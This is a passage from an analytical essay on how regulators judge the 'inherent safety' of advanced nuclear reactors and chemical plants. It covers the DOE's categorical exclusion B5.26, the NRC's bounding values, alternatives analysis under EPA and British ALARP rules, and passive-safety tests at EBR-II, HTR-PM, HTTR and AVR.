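An applicant who shows that the plant and site are within the values for an issue may cite the general finding. An applicant who does not meet a value must analyse that issue, but can still use the findings on the others. Both must look for new and significant information that could undermine a finding. Another 17 issues always need their own analysis. The commission considers the science on the remaining two, which concern electromagnetic fields, too uncertain for a conclusion.

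The commission estimated that the rule could save up to $37.7 million over 45 applications, or roughly $840,000 each. Applicants save less than they would with a full exemption, because the commission still prepares an environmental impact statement for each project.

#### Severe accidents

The draft rule required every applicant to analyse severe accidents separately. Some commenters argued that the commission's earlier work on renewing the licences of existing plants already covered the risk. The commission accepted that a general finding was possible, but not that an analysis of existing plants could apply unchanged to every new design, especially those not cooled by ordinary water. It then developed bounding values for severe accidents.

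An applicant can now either show that the plant and site meet these values and cite the general finding, or analyse severe accidents for the particular project. One of the values is a dose limit of 1 rem over 30 days with the containment not intact. Of the two invented reactors, Reactor A passes at 0.5 rem, provided that the figure covers the full 30 days. Reactor B fails by a factor of 2,000 because it loses the safeguard its result depended on.

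The test measures inherent safety only imperfectly, because a design might still get credit for other barriers, such as a coating around the fuel. The commission also considers probability when it decides whether the effects of accidents are small. Even so, a regulator can learn much more about the underlying hazard from a dose calculated without the containment than from a mitigated dose.

#### What remains of the duty to study alternatives

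The draft rule treated design alternatives for severe accidents as a separate issue. The final rule merges them with severe accidents, because the commission considers mitigation already "addressed" when a plant meets the bounding values. This reasoning resembles that of the cost test. An applicant who meets the values no longer has to search for added features of the kind the Limerick ruling forced the commission to consider.

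Applicants must still discuss alternative sites, energy sources and system designs using facts about their own project. Several commenters asked the commission to drop these subjects or settle them generally, and some argued that it had no power to carry out such alternatives anyway. The commission left the question to a later rule. As of April 2026, a demonstrated limit on severe accidents therefore excused a developer from only one kind of comparison.

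### Whether the reactors are alike

A general finding makes sense only if the things it covers are alike in the relevant way. US courts have accepted the NRC's general findings on this basis. The Supreme Court approved the method in 1983, in a case about the effects of producing nuclear fuel. A federal appeals court later held that the commission may analyse risks generally if they are "essentially common" to all plants and the analysis is "thorough and comprehensive".

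The Nuclear Information and Resource Service argues that advanced reactors fail this kind of test. The department never defines "advanced nuclear reactor", and the two executive orders it cites describe the term differently. Its evidence covers three main types, which can go wrong in different ways:

- Sodium-cooled reactors use a metal that burns in air and reacts violently with water. In some designs, bubbles in the sodium can speed up the chain reaction.
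- High-temperature gas-cooled reactors contain large amounts of graphite, which can oxidise if air gets in.
- Molten salt reactors operate at low pressure, but hot salt can corrode their materials. In some designs the fuel is dissolved in the salt, so radioactive material circulates during normal operation.

The department replies that technologies qualify through evidence, not through their resemblance to one another. It accepts three kinds of evidence: an earlier environmental review that covers the technology, successful tests or experiments, and experience from operating reactors. It points to research on coated-particle fuel, which has withstood temperatures of about 1,800°C, and to fuel in university reactors.

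This is a fair answer for a reactor that uses a fuel under the conditions in which engineers proved it. It is less convincing for the whole class, because a fuel's record does not show how a new coolant, pump or vessel will behave. The NRC was more cautious on the related question of fuel production. Its general finding does not cover metal fuel or liquid-fuelled molten salt, so developers using either have to provide their own analysis. The department's eight reviews include both fuels.

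Two past accidents also give the objectors some support. In July 1959, blocked cooling channels caused about a third of the core to overheat in the Sodium Reactor Experiment, a California reactor that could generate 6.5 megawatts of electricity. Radioactive gases escaped, and the site still needs cleaning up. In May 1986, a fuel pebble jammed in the THTR-300, a 300-megawatt gas-cooled reactor in Germany, and attempts to free it led to a radioactive release. Promoters had called that reactor inherently safe because of its heat-resistant fuel and passive cooling.

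The department cites experiments at another early sodium-cooled reactor as evidence in its favour. If operating history can help qualify a technology, the department should also count the two old accidents, even though they do not prove that such reactors normally cause significant harm and fuel technology has improved since.

### Designs that exist only on paper

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects mainly that none of the experimental reactors has enough of an operating record to justify ignoring its possible effects (Wyoming Public Media, *Feds exclude untested nuclear reactors from environmental review*, 2026). He told NPR that any reactor, however small or safe on paper, can have a severe accident, and that untried designs need a more rigorous review before anyone builds them.

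Stein partly disagrees. He considers the exclusion appropriate for some of the reactors and notes that earlier reactors the department built have not had significant environmental effects. The department says in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *'Making America Unsafe Again'* that earlier reviews of similar technologies will inform its analysis of each reactor.

Lyman's point is stronger for some reactors than for others. A severe accident in a reactor with 73 grams of fission products would be much smaller than one in a reactor with 110 kilograms, even if neither design has ever run. An operating record matters a great deal when safety depends on how a new cooling system performs, and less when the quantity of fission products alone keeps the worst case tolerable. A review of a similar design that nobody has built does not provide that record.

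The objectors also argue that the department changed its safety rules after most of the eight reviews. According to KIOS, one rule used to state that the environment "must" be protected, and now allows consideration of avoiding harm "if practical". The department can answer that its nuclear safety regulations still require a safety analysis and that the 25-rem limit still applies. This addresses part of the concern about accidents, but less of the concern about groundwater and routine releases, where the reviewers may have counted on protections that no longer exist.

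### The problem with "sufficiently"

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate's environment committee, calls the Department of Energy's reasoning circular. As EIN Presswire's *Whitehouse Files Comment on Department of Energy's Ill-Conceived "Categorical Exclusion"* reports, he argues that nobody can assume a new reactor is safe just because its designers intend it to be. He adds that B5.26 is the department's only categorical exclusion for a nuclear fission facility and has no limit on size or duration.

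The exclusion's first condition requires the department to find that the project's features reduce the risk sufficiently, so the exclusion does not assume safety. But an environmental assessment exists to determine whether a project's risks are low enough. In a legal comment, the Clean Air Task Force (CATF, 2026) therefore argues that the department has to do the core work of an assessment to decide that it does not need one.

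An agency always has to check whether a project fits an exclusion, but the exclusion normally still saves time. The check can be quick if the exclusion contains a measurable limit. Suppose B5.26 applied only to reactors whose entire stock of radioactive material, if released, would give the nearest resident a dose of less than 1 rem. A developer would calculate the stock and the dose, and an outsider could repeat the calculation. But B5.26 says "sufficiently" without giving a benchmark, so it is unclear when the check is complete. The department can either investigate each reactor in depth, which saves little time, or trust the reactor's label, as critics fear it will.

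The NRC's rule avoids most of this problem because the commission chose its values before any particular applicant came forward. Opponents had a chance to comment on the values, and an applicant can fail to meet them. But now that the values are in the rule, challenging a general finding during a licensing case requires the commission's permission, although anyone can ask it to change the rule. The commission plans to review the findings only every ten years, so a mistake in a bounding value could affect many plants before anyone corrects it.

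### The position in late 2026

B5.26 took effect on the day the Department of Energy announced it, and comments closed on 4 March. At the end of August, the department's page on the exclusion still had no response to them. On 1 September the Army adopted the exclusion for its own use, according to the Department of Energy's *Department of the Army Notice of Adoption of DOE CX B5.26* (2026). The department had anticipated that other agencies might do this, and suggested that they could follow its safety standards voluntarily or explain how their own gave the same assurance.

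No lawsuit against B5.26 appears to have been reported. The closest recent decision came in July, when a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's general analysis of severe accidents for renewing existing plants' licences, according to *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026). The ruling should encourage regulators who want to rely on general findings, but it has limited relevance to B5.26 because plants seeking renewal have operated for decades, while most reactors in the department's evidence had never operated.

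The NRC may itself move closer to exempting reactors by class. In April it widened its exclusions for routine licensing actions, such as changes to fire protection or security requirements, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*. In July it proposed a much larger change. It would exempt some new reactors from environmental review altogether and stop publishing draft reviews of others, according to Frazin's *Federal government proposes to lessen nuclear reactor environmental reviews* (2026). The public could then comment only at the start, before the commission had examined the effects. Lyman objects that people might never learn how bad an accident could be.

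The proposal matters beyond the NRC's own procedures because the department cannot authorise every reactor that its exclusion describes. The NRC generally licenses demonstration reactors that supply a utility's grid or test a design's suitability for commercial use. If its final rule exempts reactors that meet a numerical limit, developers will still have to show that their designs meet it. Exempting reactors by type would give up the main advantage of the commission's April rule.

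## The case that inherent safety can only be established by comparison

The Department of Energy's exclusion and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's bounding values both let a regulator judge a reactor's accident risk by looking at that reactor alone. Many chemical engineers would say that this can never show that a design is inherently safer, because "safer" means safer than another design. They also worry that a change that reduces one hazard often increases another, which people tend to miss unless they compare the two designs.

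### Safer than what?

Kletz, Hendershot and the Center for Chemical Process Safety all treat inherent safety as a comparison between designs on a named hazard. For example, an inspector can check the claim that a plant with 18 tonnes of chlorine is inherently safer for its neighbors than one with 90 tonnes with respect to the largest possible leak.

On this view, a developer who advertises a reactor's low-pressure coolant is already comparing the reactor with high-pressure ones. The developer has chosen the competing design and the hazard without saying so, and a poorly chosen competing design can make almost any reactor look good. In an alternatives assessment, the developer must name the competing designs and report the hazards on which the new design does worse.

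Some safety findings don't require a comparison, though. An inspector can confirm that a hazard is absent, as the IAEA's strict definition requires, without looking at a second plant. A regulator can likewise find a reactor design safe enough by relying on a calculated cap on the dose from its worst accident, but this doesn't establish that the design is safer than any other.

Whether examining one design is enough depends on what the law requires. If operators only have to stay below a limit, an inspector can check compliance by examining that design alone. If they have to reduce risk as far as they reasonably can, someone has to find out what else they could do.

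### Hazard transfer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced flammable and toxic refrigerants in the 1930s. Because CFCs barely react with anything, they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, and governments agreed to cut back CFCs in 1987. Many manufacturers then switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

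This case counts slightly against the argument for comparison. Nobody in 1930 would have listed ozone depletion as a hazard, so comparing refrigerants more carefully would not have helped. But the case does show that a ranking of designs can change when people learn about a new hazard.

Other transfers are easier to predict. Suppose a plant uses 360 tonnes of a toxic liquefied gas a year. It can install a 90-tonne tank and fill it four times a year, or an 18-tonne tank and fill it 20 times. Either tank has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of failing and losing its full contents. In one delivery in 10,000, the hose leaks and releases a tonne before someone closes the valve. All these numbers are invented.

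| | 90-tonne tank | 18-tonne tank | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible release | 90 tonnes | 18 tonnes | Small tank |
| Average time between hose leaks | 2,500 years | 500 years | Large tank |
| Average release per year from both causes | 1.3 kg | 2.2 kg | Large tank |
| Supply in a full tank if deliveries stop | 91 days | 18 days | Large tank |

The small tank protects the neighbours from a very large leak, but it exposes the workers who connect the hoses to five times as many leaks and people along the delivery route to five times as many tankers. The large tank also has a lower average release, but that may be the wrong measure, because a big cloud can reach a school that a small one would not. If harm grows with the square of the quantity released, the small tank is more than 15 times better.

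An engineer could therefore reasonably argue for either tank. A regulator who saw only the small one would notice its low stock and have little reason to ask about hoses.

### Methyl isocyanate at Bayer CropScience

One of the most thorough public comparisons of this kind followed the August 2008 explosion of a pressure vessel at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, which killed two employees. Debris hit a storage tank about 70 feet away, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). The tank could hold 6,700 gallons of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

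A steel blast mat protected the tank, which did not leak. But *Report examines methyl isocyanate risk*, in Safety+Health, reports that US Chemical Safety Board investigators found debris could have struck a pipe and released the chemical. The board asked the council, a scientific advisory body, to study the alternatives.

The National Research Council's committee had to identify ways of using less methyl isocyanate or none, estimate their costs and benefits, and compare its analysis with the assessments that Bayer and the plant's previous owners had made. It considered four broad options:

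- Bayer could keep the existing process and its stored methyl isocyanate.
- It could rearrange its equipment to store less and move it over shorter distances.
- It could make methyl isocyanate by a different process and use it up immediately, with no storage.
- It could make the pesticides by a chemical route that never involves methyl isocyanate.

The committee looked at factors such as cost, waste and product yield as well as safety, and no option was best on all of them. For example, one well-known alternative route to carbaryl, a pesticide the plant used to make, avoids methyl isocyanate but still requires phosgene, a toxic gas.

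Making methyl isocyanate only as it is needed also leaves other hazards in place. DuPont did this for decades at an insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. In November 2014 a different toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, leaked there and killed four workers. DuPont's choice may still have been right, since storing a large stock of methyl isocyanate would have added a hazard without removing the methyl mercaptan.

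The committee found that Bayer had tried to reduce the risk and, after the explosion, had cut its stock of methyl isocyanate by about 80%. But it also found that Bayer had not included all the elements of inherently safer processing in its assessments, and Safety+Health reports that the committee advised the company to build them formally into its safety management and training. This criticism concerns how Bayer made its decision, not whether another process would have been better overall.

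The study offers evidence for both sides of the dispute. Bayer had carried out hazard assessments for years without systematically considering what else it could build, which suggests that companies do not always do this unprompted. But a committee of experts wrote more than 200 pages without finding a clearly best option. By the time the committee reported, Bayer had decided to stop making methyl isocyanate at Institute.

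### The federal rule on safer alternatives

A 2024 rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires manufacturers of petroleum products, coal products and chemicals to compare alternatives in a "safer technology and alternatives analysis" if their processes fall into the strictest of the agency's three accident-prevention programmes. They must repeat the analysis at least every five years as part of their regular hazard review, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

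Most of these plants only have to carry out the analysis. Some must also assess whether the inherently safer options they find are practicable. The consultancy Primatech lists three groups:

- refineries and chemical plants within a mile of another such plant with a regulated process
- refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make a high-octane ingredient of petrol
- refineries and chemical plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard review.

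A plant in one of these groups must then adopt at least one inherently safer design, passive measure, or combination of active and procedural measures that protects people about as well. An operator can therefore comply by adding detectors and training without reducing the hazard itself. Because design changes often move hazards elsewhere, this flexibility is probably sensible, but it means the rule does not guarantee any inherent safety.

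The choice between hydrofluoric and sulphuric acid at refineries shows why a regulator might hesitate to require one or the other. A hydrofluoric acid leak can form a toxic cloud that drifts into the surrounding area. Sulphuric acid, which many refineries use instead, is much less prone to this, but refineries consume far more of it, so tankers have to deliver more acid and take away more spent acid. Whether switching is worthwhile depends partly on what surrounds the refinery and which route the tankers take.

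#### The proposed revision

No company has yet had to carry out the federal analysis. The EPA first adopted a version in 2017, with deadlines in 2021 or later, and rescinded it in 2019. It adopted the present version in 2024 with a deadline of 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). In February 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw most of the present version.

Under the proposal, existing plants would no longer have to do the analysis or adopt a measure. Companies in any industry would carry out one initial analysis for each newly designed and built process in the strictest programme. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) notes that the EPA has long held that such analyses work best while engineers are still designing a process.

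Comments closed on 11 May, and the EPA expected to publish a final rule late in 2026. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal on 24 September in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Unless the EPA finalises the change, the 2027 deadline stands.

The American Chemistry Council (2024), the chemical industry's main trade association, argued that any duty to analyse alternatives should apply only while companies design and develop new processes. The EPA now proposes much the same, and for more industries. Even while deregulating, the EPA would therefore keep the comparison for new chemical processes, when changes are cheapest. The Department of Energy's exclusion, by contrast, waives the comparison for new reactors at the same stage of design.

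### Contra Costa County

Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, already has such a rule. The county has several refineries and chemical plants close to houses, and after a series of accidents it adopted an Industrial Safety Ordinance in 1998. The ordinance requires operators to consider inherently safer systems and to document their reasons if they reject one as infeasible. Richmond, a city in the county, later adopted a similar ordinance for plants within its limits.

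The county has reported fewer and less severe accidents for much of the time since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the ordinance covers only a handful of plants and one or two accidents can change the trend. State rules and company practices also changed in the same years.

A fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in August 2012 exposed a weakness in this approach. A corroded pipe ruptured, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The pipe was carbon steel, which sulphur compounds in hot oil can corrode. Steel with more chromium resists this corrosion much better, and Chevron's specialists had recommended inspecting or replacing the carbon steel pipes years earlier. The Chemical Safety Board found that the company's reviews of inherently safer systems had not led it to make the change, and the Board recommended stricter requirements.

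A duty to consider alternatives can evidently turn into paperwork. The duty is still worth keeping, because a serious comparison of the two steels would have directly addressed the cause of the fire. But the fire suggests that someone independent needs to check whether the comparison was serious.

### The British duty to reduce risk

British law requires operators to do more than meet a fixed safety limit. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Nuclear regulators treat this as equivalent to reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

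An operator must take a safety measure unless its cost in money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The US test is more lenient because it rejects a change as soon as the cost exceeds the benefit. The difference could have mattered for the AP600's second type of valve, which failed the US test in the staff's hundredfold case because it cost about 1.2 times its benefit. That ratio would be hard to call grossly disproportionate, although the trouble of finding a second supplier would also count as a cost.

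Most operators keep this from becoming endless calculation by following established good practice. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Preliminary Safety Report (PSR) Chapter 27* (2025) explains that the people who develop standards and good practice consider what is reasonably practicable. Meeting those standards and practices is therefore often enough, provided that any further improvement would be disproportionate. If standards are missing or do not fully apply, the operator has to work through possible measures until the next one would cost grossly too much.

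Good practice in this sense is a comparison that others have already made. An operator can reuse it if it fits the plant, just as an applicant in the United States can cite a general finding under the same condition. A practice also needs approval from a recognised authority, such as the nuclear regulator. GE Hitachi accepts that a design feature does not qualify as good practice just because another company has used it.

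### The BWRX-300

The BWRX-300 is a boiling water reactor that would generate about 300 megawatts of electricity. GE Hitachi presents it as the simplest of the company's ten generations of designs. Water circulates through the core naturally, so the reactor needs no recirculation pumps. If pressure rises, large condensers turn steam back into water, which removes the need for safety relief valves. Valves attached directly to the reactor vessel can isolate a broken pipe.

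These features do not excuse the company from the British duty. To build the reactor in the UK, a licensee would have to demonstrate that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable. GE Hitachi submitted its January 2025 chapter for the generic design assessment, in which British regulators examine a design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The company sets out a process in three phases:

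1. It reviews the whole design against earlier reactors, good practice, operating experience and risk analysis, and lists any shortfalls.
2. It develops options for each shortfall, weighs them and records why it rejected the others.
3. It reviews the whole design again and repeats the process until no reasonably practicable improvement remains.

If the company finds nothing to improve in some area, it still has to justify that finding and leave a record that others can audit.

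Much of the case rests on earlier versions of the reactor. GE Hitachi cites more than 2,000 reactor-years of experience with its boiling water reactors and describes how each generation removed equipment that could fail. This is good evidence that the BWRX-300 improves on its predecessors, but it does not compare the design with other types of reactor, such as gas-cooled ones. GE Hitachi applies the British duty here by looking for better features within a chosen design.

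Passive features also make it harder to reuse good practice. GE Hitachi says that a practice developed for other reactors may bring no benefit to one that relies on inherent characteristics and passive systems. That is reasonable, since a rule about pump reliability is irrelevant to a reactor without pumps. But the company adds that some unique features may conflict with existing practice, and that its own design standards may then represent good practice "where demonstrated". If a regulator applied that condition loosely, a developer with a sufficiently new design could be judged by its own standards.

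Timing is another concern. GE Hitachi expects to do only the first phase during the generic assessment and does not claim to have reached a final ALARP position. It plans no design changes in that period and would carry possible improvements forward to site licensing. Yet the company says that changing equipment after construction is slower and more expensive. A higher cost makes it easier to argue that a change is grossly disproportionate, so the longer a developer waits to compare options, the fewer of them the duty will require.

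The chapter gives a nuclear example of hazard transfer. Some ways of managing spent fuel reduce radioactive discharges and the public's dose but increase the dose to workers. The company says it must strike an overall balance in its assessment, which it could not do by examining the public's dose alone.

### Is the comparison worth its cost?

The refiners' trade association calls the EPA's draft rule "unwarranted, prohibitively expensive" and says it would not improve safety, E&E News reports in *Potentially lethal chemical takes center stage in EPA reg fight*. The EPA's figures give the objection about cost some support. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates what companies would save over ten years if the agency withdrew the duties.

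| Duty under the 2024 rule | Cost over ten years, undiscounted |
|---|---|
| Initial analysis of alternatives | $176 million |
| Assessment of practicability | $257 million |
| Adopting measures | $1,700 million |

The total cost is about $2.1 billion, or $213 million a year. Earthjustice counts $6.74 billion of property damage from accidents at regulated plants since 2004, a little over $300 million a year. The rule would have to prevent roughly two-thirds of that damage to pay for itself on property alone. This seems unlikely, especially as many of the accidents happened at plants that the analysis does not cover. But avoiding property damage is far from the only benefit, since the same record includes 113 deaths and more than 760,000 people who had to evacuate or shelter.

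However, about 80% of the cost comes from adopting measures, and only 20%, or about $43 million a year, comes from looking for them and checking that they are practicable. The objection is therefore much stronger against a duty to adopt something than against a duty to compare. A comparison prevents nothing if the operator ignores it, as the Chevron fire suggests, but an operator who is free to choose can spend only on changes that seem worthwhile.

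The record also contains no American disaster on the scale of Bhopal. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year of a chemical disaster somewhere in the country that would cost $20 billion. That would add $200 million to the expected yearly loss, nearly the full cost of the rule. At 0.1%, it would add $20 million. Nobody can tell from a few decades of experience which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, and analysts face the same difficulty with severe reactor accidents.

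#### Long lists of options

A designer can always think of another design. The American Chemistry Council complained that ambiguities in the draft rule would make it hard to comply. A developer may also reasonably fear that an opponent will keep suggesting alternatives until the project runs out of money.

A duty to compare designs need not mean considering every alternative. US environmental law requires only a reasonable range of alternatives, and the EPA requires only some plants to assess whether alternatives are practicable. In Britain, good practice settles most questions, and GE Hitachi plans to match the depth of each comparison to the level of risk. These limits don't guarantee a short process, since people can argue over what is reasonable.

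#### Little measurable gain

Accidents were already becoming less common before the 2024 rule. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) cites EPA counts of 147 reportable accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a fall of 45%. The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters* reports that the American Chemistry Council told a hearing in March 2026 that its members had 22% fewer unplanned releases in 2024 than in 2017. In testimony to Congress, Shah (2024) partly credited the low accident rate to the close match between existing rules and industry standards.

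These figures suggest that the older rules and standards were doing some good. They do not show whether an analysis of alternatives would have prevented some of the remaining 81 accidents. Simple counts also treat a small leak the same as the Richmond fire, which probably accounts for most of the 20,150 people whom Earthjustice lists as injured or seeking treatment since 2004.

The EPA wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that its standards reduce accidents. The agency is partly responsible for the lack of data on the analysis of alternatives. It withdrew the 2017 version before any plant had to comply and may now do the same with the 2024 version, so the federal requirement has not yet been able to produce any data.

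Hazard reviews mainly examine how the present plant could fail and whether its safeguards are adequate. They also cover part of the ranking from inherent to procedural protection, as Primatech notes, and some critics consider comparing alternative designs redundant because plants already do these reviews. But Bayer had done them, and the council's committee still found that it had not fully considered how to avoid the hazard.

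## What must be shown before an inherent feature is relied on

Both sides of the dispute accept that a design can put a real limit on harm, but they disagree about how to prove that it does. Supporters can point to reactors that lost their cooling and stabilized without intervention, while critics can cite a passive cooler that stopped working at Fukushima and a German reactor that ran far hotter than its operators thought.

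After a failure, a reactor has to stop its chain reaction, remove the heat its fission products still give off, and contain those products. An inherent feature may do only one of these.

### Stopping the chain reaction

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat. On 3 April 1986, its operators bypassed the automatic shutdown that a loss of flow would trigger, then switched off the pumps that cooled the core while the reactor was at full power. In a second test from full power, they stopped the flow that carried heat away to the steam plant. Both times the reactor shut down without control rods or operator action. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden et al., 1987) reports no damage to the core or the plant.

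In the first test, the shutdown happened in four steps:

1. The pumps slowed, so the sodium spent longer in the core and became hotter.
2. The heat made the sodium and the core's metal parts expand. With the core slightly more spread out, more neutrons escaped without splitting another atom.
3. The chain reaction weakened, and the power fell along with the flow.
4. Hot sodium rose and cooler sodium sank, which kept some coolant moving after the pumps had stopped.

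The fuel mattered too, because fuel cools as the power falls, and cooler fuel strengthens the chain reaction again. EBR-II's metal fuel conducts heat well and was never much hotter than the sodium around it, so this opposing effect was small. Planchon and colleagues expect a reactor with oxide fuel to respond much less favourably, because oxide conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter inside.

In the second test, the sodium entering the core warmed up because its heat had nowhere to go. Engineers can estimate how much warming it takes to stop the reaction. They measure the tendency of a chain reaction to grow in units called dollars. Going from full power to zero would add 0.30 dollars as the reactor cooled, while each extra degree Celsius at the inlet removed about 0.0072 dollars. The two effects balance at

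0.30 ÷ 0.0072 ≈ 42°C

The power had indeed died away by the time the inlet was about 42°C warmer.

This is strong evidence, partly because the engineers predicted the results. They ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at about a sixth of full power, and compared each result with their calculations. The measured temperatures near the top of the core agreed well with the predictions.

The tests also had limits, because the peak temperature depended heavily on how quickly the pumps stopped. At full power, the predicted peak for the fuel's metal cladding was 604°C if the pumps took 600 seconds to stop, up to 672°C at 300 seconds, and 802°C at 95 seconds. The usual limit for a foreseeable fault was 715°C, so the engineers first had to show that the fuel could briefly survive above it. Even the 95-second stop required a modification that kept each pump connected to its spinning motor-generator set.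 If the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would have needed an emergency shutdown, and the engineers kept a special one ready.

They also cut power to the motors that move the control rods, because a rod withdrawn by mistake could easily have outweighed the effects of expansion. The rods could still drop in an emergency. The tests therefore showed that EBR-II could survive two particular failures, but not that it could survive everything that might raise its power.

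The second test also shows little about where the heat would eventually go. The engineers had stopped the coolers from starting automatically, so most of the heat stayed in the reactor's large pool of sodium. A plant would need some way to cool the pool in the following days.

### Removing the heat that remains

The HTR-PM at Shidaowan in China has two pebble-bed reactors, in which helium flows through a heap of 6-centimetre fuel balls. In August and September 2023, engineers led by Tsinghua University switched off the helium blower and the feedwater pump of each reactor in turn. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that temperatures peaked at around 900°C, then fell and levelled off over 50 hours of monitoring.

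The fuel's limit is 1,620°C, which suggests a margin of about 700 degrees. This comparison is a little misleading because the 900°C comes from the components that the engineers monitored, not from the fuel.

The reactor can cool itself because its core is large for the power it produces. According to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, the core produces about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth as much as a pressurised water reactor's. Heat escapes through the core and the vessel wall to a cooling system outside.

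A simplified calculation shows why the designers also had to limit the core's diameter. In a long cylinder that gives off heat evenly and loses it through its side, the difference in temperature between centre and edge settles at

ΔT = qR² ÷ 4k

Here q is the heat produced per cubic metre, R is the radius and k measures how well the material conducts heat. If the heat has fallen to 0.5% of full power, or 16 kilowatts per cubic metre, the radius is 1.5 metres and k is 15 watts per metre per degree, the centre would be 600°C hotter than the edge. With twice the radius and the same power density, it would be 2,400°C hotter.

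A developer who widens the core to sell cheaper electricity can therefore lose the inherent feature without changing the fuel or the coolant. Developers face some pressure to do this, since the Chinese researchers put the HTR-PM's generating cost about 20% above that of commercial pressurised water reactors. The researchers would rather build more reactors of the same size. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, explains that designers commonly keep each reactor to about 200 megawatts of heat and connect several to one plant.

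*The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, is more careful than the headlines about what the tests established. It gives each reactor's capacity as 250 megawatts of heat, but the tests began at 200. Starting at 250 would leave about 25% more heat to remove. The shutdown rods also dropped into the core during the tests, so the engineers demonstrated passive cooling but not that the chain reaction would stop without the rods. The engineers relied on calculations for an accident in which the helium escapes.

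A smaller Japanese reactor, the HTTR, fills part of this gap. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, reports that the fuel stayed below 1,600°C when its engineers stopped the helium circulators and kept the control rods out. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists three such tests, two at 9 megawatts and one at 30. In each test, the chain reaction restarted for a time before the reactor stabilised. The engineers also switched off the system that cools the outside of the vessel in only one test, at 9 megawatts. The Japanese results cannot simply be added to the Chinese ones, because the HTTR has about an eighth of the HTR-PM's power per reactor and holds its fuel in fixed blocks.

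### Keeping the radioactive material in

Both reactors rely on coated-particle fuel. Each particle is about a millimetre across and has a uranium core inside layers of carbon and silicon carbide. An HTR-PM fuel ball contains about 12,000 of them. If the coatings hold, the fission products stay inside even when the reactor has no cooling and no pressure-tight building.

Researchers have tested the coatings by heating used fuel to the temperatures expected in an accident. Rainer Moormann of the Jülich research centre in Germany accepts in Nuclear Engineering International that heating modern fuel at 1,600°C for 100 hours caused no additional particles to fail when the fuel had low or medium burn-up (the amount of energy a reactor has extracted from it). The fuel also leaked very little of its fission products, except for one form of silver.

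Moormann objects to treating 1,600°C as a general limit because he considers it too optimistic for fuel with high burn-up, for sudden power surges and for longer heating. Metals such as caesium can gradually seep through uncracked coatings, and faster when the fuel is hot. In one experiment, good-quality fuel irradiated near the top of its normal temperature range leaked more than researchers expected. Moormann would lower the permitted operating temperature by 100 to 150 degrees.

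The heating tests are good evidence for fuel of the same quality and similar burn-up, in an accident that lasts about as long as the tests. These limits matter because the Department of Energy cites coated-fuel tests and EBR-II experiments to support its exclusion for advanced reactors.

#### The hot core of the AVR

The AVR, a 46-megawatt pebble-bed reactor at Jülich in Germany, shows what can go wrong when nobody knows the starting temperature. It closed in 1988 after about 21 years. Moving pebbles would destroy ordinary instruments, so its operators mostly calculated the core temperature. They expected the fuel surface to reach at most 1,070°C when the helium left the core at 950°C.

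In September 1986 they began adding 190 graphite balls, each containing 20 wires with different melting points. By looking at which wires had melted, they could tell the highest temperature each ball had reached. Moormann's *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation* gives these results for the 144 balls that had left the core by mid-1988.

| Highest temperature | Balls fed into the inner core | Balls fed into the outer core |
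|---|---|---|
| 920–1,072°C | 35% | 0% |
| 1,073–1,280°C | 58% | 69% |
| Above 1,280°C | 7% | 31% |

Every ball from the outer core had been hotter than the calculated maximum. All the wires had melted in nearly a third of them, so nobody knows the true peak temperature. Moormann roughly estimates it at 1,380 to 1,420°C. After the first results, the reactor lost its permission to run at 950°C.

The fuel had also leaked. The independent AVR-Expertengruppe (2015) concluded that, at least at times, a few per cent of the core's caesium-137 had escaped from the fuel. Contamination of the helium rose sharply between 1974 and 1976, after the operators raised the helium's temperature, and the group considers this a clear sign that heat was partly to blame. The group could not fully explain the leakage, partly because the reactor typically held six to eight types of experimental fuel at once.

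Researchers also disagree about why the core was so hot. *The Re-Evaluation of the AVR Melt-Wire Experiment Using Modern Methods* examines how much helium may have bypassed the core and notes that many people blame features peculiar to the AVR. Moormann doubts that bypass flow explains the hot spots. He suspects that pebbles packed more tightly in places, which would produce more heat and let less helium through. If he is right, other pebble-bed reactors could have the same problem.

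The AVR had nevertheless passed tests of its inherent safety. When its operators stopped the cooling without shutting the reactor down, the chain reaction stopped by itself. In a simulated loss of coolant, the measured temperatures in the inner core matched the calculated maximum. These tests did not show how hot the core became in normal operation.

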